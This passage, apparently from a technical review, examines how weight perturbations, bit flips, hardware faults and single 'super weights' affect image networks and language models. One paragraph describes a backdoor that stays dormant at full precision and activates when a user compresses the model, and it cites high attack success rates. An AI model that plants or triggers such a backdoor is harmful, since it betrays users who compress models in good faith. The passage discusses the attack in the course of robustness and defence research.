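The order of the layers fits the prediction, but the experiment doesn't show that the growth is exponential, because accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to the size of a perturbation. The theorem also concerns a perturbation's absolute length. Random ReLU networks without biases preserve its relative size, so noise of a given relative size should be equally harmful in every layer. Something the theorem doesn't cover must therefore make the first layer of the trained network more sensitive.

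Raghu and colleagues found that in a convolutional network without normalization, curves barely grew at the start of training but grew exponentially with depth later, as the weights became larger. In a similar network with batch normalization, the normalization layers shortened the curves.

None of these networks had residual connections, and results from later work on networks that do have them are mixed. *DRIFT* (2026) injects errors into a diffusion transformer, a model that generates images, and finds the first block much more fragile than the middle and later ones. Its hypothesis is that the skip connections increasingly dominate the signal, so an error in a later block is relatively small. Raghu and colleagues found the same order, but the proposed reason here is different.

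Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, measured the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's weights in a ResNet32 trained on CIFAR-10. The most sensitive layers were in the middle, with sharp peaks in layers 10 to 18. If sensitivity depended only on how much a perturbation grows through the remaining layers, it would peak at the first layer. Layers with more weights tend to have larger gradients, which could hide this growth, but layer size can't fully explain the result because the layers with the most weights are at the end of a ResNet32.

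### Noise in every layer

Rounding a whole model disturbs all of its layers at once. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, models this by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight matrix and to every signal that a matrix multiplies. The noise is η times the typical size of the numbers it is added to. To first order, the output changes by

η × (r₁J₁ξ₁ + r₂J₂ξ₂ + …)

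where rᵢ is the typical size of the numbers at place i, Jᵢ is the Jacobian from there to the output, and ξᵢ is random noise of size 1. Since the noise at one place is unrelated to the noise at another, the squared sizes of the terms add up on average. The amplification G is the relative change in the output per unit of η, so G² is a sum with one contribution from each place.

To find how G depends on depth, Tarawneh assumes norm-preserving propagation, which means that a disturbance equal to 1% of the signal has the same relative effect on the output whichever hidden layer it starts in. Each layer of a plain network then adds the same amount to G². In a residual network that multiplies its branches by s, the noise inside a branch shrinks by s before it joins the shared signal. For D layers this gives

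G² = G₀² + κs²D

where G₀² comes from the first and last layers, κ depends on the architecture and width, and a plain network has s = 1. The table shows the result when G₀² and κ are both 1.

| Network | Growth with depth | G at 16 layers | G at 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | approaches √D | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Residual, s = 1/√8 at every depth | slower, approaching √D only in very deep networks | 1.7 | 3.0 |
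| Residual, s = 1/√D | none | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The growth is this slow because of the assumption that layers don't amplify existing error. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), a study of bit flips, instead lets each layer multiply the existing error by λ before adding new error with variance ν. After 50 layers, the total variance is about 5ν if λ is 0.9, 50ν if λ is 1, and 66,000ν if λ is 1.1. According to the paper, deep networks without residual connections or careful normalization are highly susceptible to such avalanches. In its formula, however, only λ determines whether an avalanche occurs, and a plain network can have a λ below 1. In the theory of random networks, a residual block's average squared gain can't fall below 1, so skip connections don't prevent an avalanche unless the branches are weak or the network normalizes its signals.

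Tarawneh tested the depth laws on small fully connected networks trained to recognize clothing. Amplification scaled as depth to the power of 0.55 in plain networks, 0.29 in residual networks with fixed branches and −0.06 in those with depth-scaled branches, close to the predictions. In plain networks with up to 24 layers, every hidden layer contributed about equally to G². Noise in early layers was therefore no more harmful than noise in late ones, whereas exponential growth would have made it more harmful.

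The two residual designs are identical at eight layers, where both tolerate noise up to η = 0.38 before accuracy falls halfway to chance. At 64 layers, the design with depth-scaled branches tolerates noise up to 0.41, and the one with fixed branches up to 0.20. Both designs have skip connections, so the difference must come from the strength of the branches.

The assumption mostly failed in trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, which tended to weaken perturbations slightly. Amplification hardly changed with depth in plain convolutional networks (an exponent of −0.03), and the result was exactly the same in residual networks with depth-scaled branches. The plain networks had at most 16 layers, so a difference could still appear in deeper ones. The 48-layer version of the language model GPT-2 tolerated twice as much noise as the 12-layer version, but the deeper versions are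 also wider.

Even where the growth law failed, G predicted how much noise a network could tolerate. Across the networks Tarawneh trained, the tolerance was about 1.45/G, with a typical deviation of 14%. But G averages over random noise, so a low G doesn't rule out severe damage from a deliberately chosen edit.

Training with noise roughly doubled the tolerance of shallow networks, but the benefit shrank with depth. It was gone by 24 layers in plain fully connected networks, while residual networks with depth-scaled branches still tolerated 1.9 times as much noise at 64 layers. This agrees with Kumano and colleagues' finding that deep, narrow plain networks are hard to train adversarially, although the noise here is random rather than adversarial.

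### The smallest edit that works

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* asks how small a change to one weight matrix can be if the network must produce a chosen output. Let z = Wa be what the layer computes now, and let z* be a value that the later layers would turn into the chosen output. The edit has to satisfy ΔWa = z* − z. The smallest matrix that does so is

ΔW = (z* − z)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

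and its Frobenius norm is ‖z* − z‖ / ‖a‖. If a has length 5 and z has to move by 1, the smallest edit has size 0.2. The attacker can also require other inputs to keep their present outputs. The formula then uses the pseudoinverse of a matrix that holds all of the inputs to the layer, and the smallest edit can only get larger.

The formula needs a z*, so the theorem assumes that the later layers can be run backwards near the current signal. A leaky ReLU satisfies this assumption because it shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. An ordinary ReLU satisfies it only if its inputs are positive both before and after the edit. If the later layers get narrower, several values of z* may produce the same output. Any of them gives an edit that works, though perhaps not the smallest one.

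Skip connections don't change the form of the formula, but they can change the sizes of a and z* − z. A skip connection before the altered layer affects only a, while one that goes around the layer or comes after it is part of the map from z to the output. If plain layers shrink perturbations, z has to move further to change the output by a given amount, so skip connections that prevent the shrinking would let the attack succeed with a smaller weight change. But plain layers may also shrink the margin that the attacker has to overcome.

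In a five-layer plain network trained on a toy problem, the calculated minimum edit needed to flip the label was 0.42 in the first layer and about 0.10 in each of the last two. Early layers were the hardest to attack, the reverse of what Raghu and colleagues found for random noise. One likely reason is that the first layer received only two numbers, so ‖a‖ may have been small. When the researchers searched for edits by training one layer at a time, every edit that flipped the label was larger than the calculated minimum.

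The exact formula doesn't cover edits to several layers, so the paper also derives a Lipschitz bound of the same form as the certificate for input perturbations. An edit can change the label only if its size is at least m / (√2 L), where m is again the margin but L is now the largest gain from the weights to the class scores. For one image and a ResNet-18, this threshold was about 0.003. As the researchers removed more of the network's weights, the label stayed the same until the size of the edit exceeded 0.07, more than 20 times the threshold. They estimated L from the gain at a single setting of the weights, so the threshold isn't a strict guarantee.

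In Phi-2, a language model with skip connections, the researchers replaced the later layers with a linear approximation. Later layers were more sensitive than earlier ones, as in the toy network.

These results are relevant to backdoors because compressing a model also changes its weights. An attacker can train a model that behaves normally at full precision but has a backdoor that becomes active when the user compresses it. On CIFAR-10, compressing the last layer raised the attack success rate from about 10% (chance level) to 96% in the plain VGG16 and 98% in ResNet-18. Because no layers follow the last one, this test couldn't show whether plain layers dilute the disturbance. For a given input, a defender can use the bound to calculate how much compression is too little to activate such a backdoor, as long as the estimate of L is sound.

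### Faults and bit flips across architectures

Duan and co-authors developed a defence against weight attacks, and their unprotected baselines allow a comparison between a residual network (ResNet32) and a plain one (VGG16). The table shows the percentage of initially correctly classified images that each network misclassified after an attack. Each cell lists ResNet32 first, then VGG16.

| Change to the weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
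|---|---|---|---|
| 50 chosen bits flipped | 82.3 / 70.6 | 76.0 / 72.4 | 84.5 / 81.2 |
| A few whole channels altered | 93.4 / 89.2 | 89.7 / 88.8 | 90.8 / 80.1 |
| Small changes to many weights | 20.4 / 23.1 | 29.6 / 25.7 | 59.1 / 50.4 |

The residual network does worse than VGG16 in eight of the nine comparisons, which is consistent with the claim about skip connections. But the VGG16 file is about 30 times as large, so 50 bits are a much smaller share of its weights. Results for two vision transformers that connect their layers in the same way suggest that size matters. DeiT-Tiny was easier to break than the larger DeiT-Small in all six tests, even though the attacker could alter twice as many hidden dimensions in DeiT-Small.

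Physical faults give a less clear ranking. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), researchers fired electromagnetic pulses at a small AI processor while it ran one of three networks. Lasting faults followed 19% of the pulses with VGG-11, 24% with ResNet-18 and 31% with ResNet-50. Outright failures were about twice as common with VGG-11 (40%) as with either ResNet (19%). The researchers hypothesize that VGG-11 had fewer lasting faults because its wide final layers absorb a single corrupted value more easily, an explanation that doesn't involve skip connections.

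Networks with skip connections also differ from one another in how they respond to weight changes. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) reports that random bit flips make Swin lose accuracy more abruptly than ViT and DeiT, two other vision transformers. The tests left out the highest exponent bit, so they don't cover the most destructive flips.

### Single weights in language models

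Removing one weight out of billions can break some language models. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and the model wrote gibberish. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

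The weight is in the last matrix of an early feed-forward network, where it multiplies a number that is already very large. This number is aⱼ in the first-order formula, so removing the weight causes a very large disturbance. The product enters the model's running signal as a massive activation, a single entry far larger than the rest. This entry keeps its position and size through the later layers, which Yu and colleagues attribute to skip connections.

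To see how much of the damage came from losing this activation, they removed the weight but restored the activation where it first appears. Average accuracy rose to 50.1%, which by their calculation recovers about 42% of the loss. The true figure may be lower, because two of the seven accuracies listed for the repaired model look like copying errors. Both match the original model's to two decimal places, while the repaired model is still far behind on the other five tasks. On those five, the repair recovers about 31% of the loss, so most of the weight's importance seems to come from effects other than this activation.

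A small experiment supports the claim that skip connections aid retention. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, with and without skip connections. Massive activations appeared in the first layer of both, but they persisted through the network with skip connections and gradually faded in the one without. However, a massive activation is part of the clean signal and much larger than any adversarial perturbation.

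Skip connections don't guarantee that the activation lasts to the end, because later blocks can learn to cancel it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations through Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B. Early blocks create them, and late blocks cancel them by adding nearly the exact opposite.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect of removing these weights by zeroing the ones that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude in all five, and 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B. In five other models they chose weights by size alone, and removing those had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But Yu and colleagues found their weights by looking for spikes in the activations,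 so a search by size may have missed such weights in the other models.

Massive activations may protect a model against small changes to its input. A large, constant entry can push the input of a ReLU far from zero, so a small perturbation can't switch the ReLU on or off. Fahradyan and colleagues tested this by zeroing the four largest activations in a small GPT model and then attacking its representations of the input tokens. The share of predictions that survived the attack fell from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random activations left it at 57%. Accuracy without an attack also fell, from 63% to 26%, so general damage to the model may account for part of the drop in robustness.
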